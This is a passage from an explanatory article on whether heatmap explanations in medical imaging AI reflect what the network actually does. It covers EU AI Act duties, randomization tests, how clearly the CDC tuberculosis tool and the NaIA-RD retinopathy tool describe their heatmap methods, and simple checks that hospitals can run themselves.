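The European Union's AI Act classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Makers must design these so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover human oversight and the system's limits. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI built into medical devices. The Act's right to an explanation of certain automated decisions does not extend to medical devices.

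None of the duties that Durak and colleagues describe requires a randomization test, or any other test of whether a heatmap reflects the network. A duty to make the output interpretable concerns what a user can do with a result such as "82% likelihood of malignancy", so a maker might meet it with clear instructions and error rates, without showing a heatmap. The lack of a required test is easy to miss because writers often say that regulators expect interpretability. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) does so when it criticises the field because only 18.8% of the studies it covers include any explanation.

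A rule that simply required heatmaps could do harm, because the easiest way to comply would be to add whichever method produces the best-looking maps. Durak and colleagues describe the 2018 randomization results as a landmark, yet recommend Grad-CAM as the natural choice for seeing where a model is focusing. Grad-CAM's record in the randomization tests makes it a defensible choice among the common methods, but it has still failed to show clinicians when a network is wrong.

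### What a hospital can find out about a product

A hospital can look up how a product's heatmaps fared in these tests only if it knows which method produced them. Some developers of tools outside the commercial market name the method. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a network to detect signs of tuberculosis on the chest radiographs of immigrants and refugees. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* reports that the network's developers used Grad-CAM and XRAI. They had no boxes drawn by radiologists to check the maps against, so they looked at a small selection of maps for correct and false alarms, a step they called exploratory. Grad-CAM has one of the best records in the randomization tests, and XRAI has one of the worst.

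NaIA-RD is a custom-built tool that screens for diabetic eye disease. According to *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, it computes integrated gradients in 20 steps, groups the highlighted pixels into clusters and draws a circle around each cluster on the photograph. It does this only when the network predicts disease. The developers cite evidence that heatmaps can raise graders' accuracy and confidence but also slow them down.

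The circles are easy to read, but this could be a drawback. A raw integrated gradients map is often visibly noisy, which might make a clinician cautious. A neat circle looks like the output of a detection network trained on marked lesions, although it comes from a classifier, through a method that failed on both diseases in the 2021 chest study. A clinician would not be able to tell from the display which kind of network had produced it.

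Even published descriptions can leave the heatmap method unclear. Rainey and colleagues call their heatmaps Grad-CAM in one passage and attribute their saliency maps to a different technique in another. Users of a closed product, such as the commercial prototype that Zhang and colleagues tested, may have no information about the method.

A randomization test requires access to the model's weights, so for most commercial products only the maker could run one. Durak and colleagues advise radiologists to take large disagreements between explanation methods to the vendor or their informatics team rather than pick the map that matches their own view. A hospital can repeat the marker experiment, because it needs only the product's output. Staff could paste one hospital's laterality marker onto another's radiographs, or cover a chest drain, and see whether the diagnosis changes.
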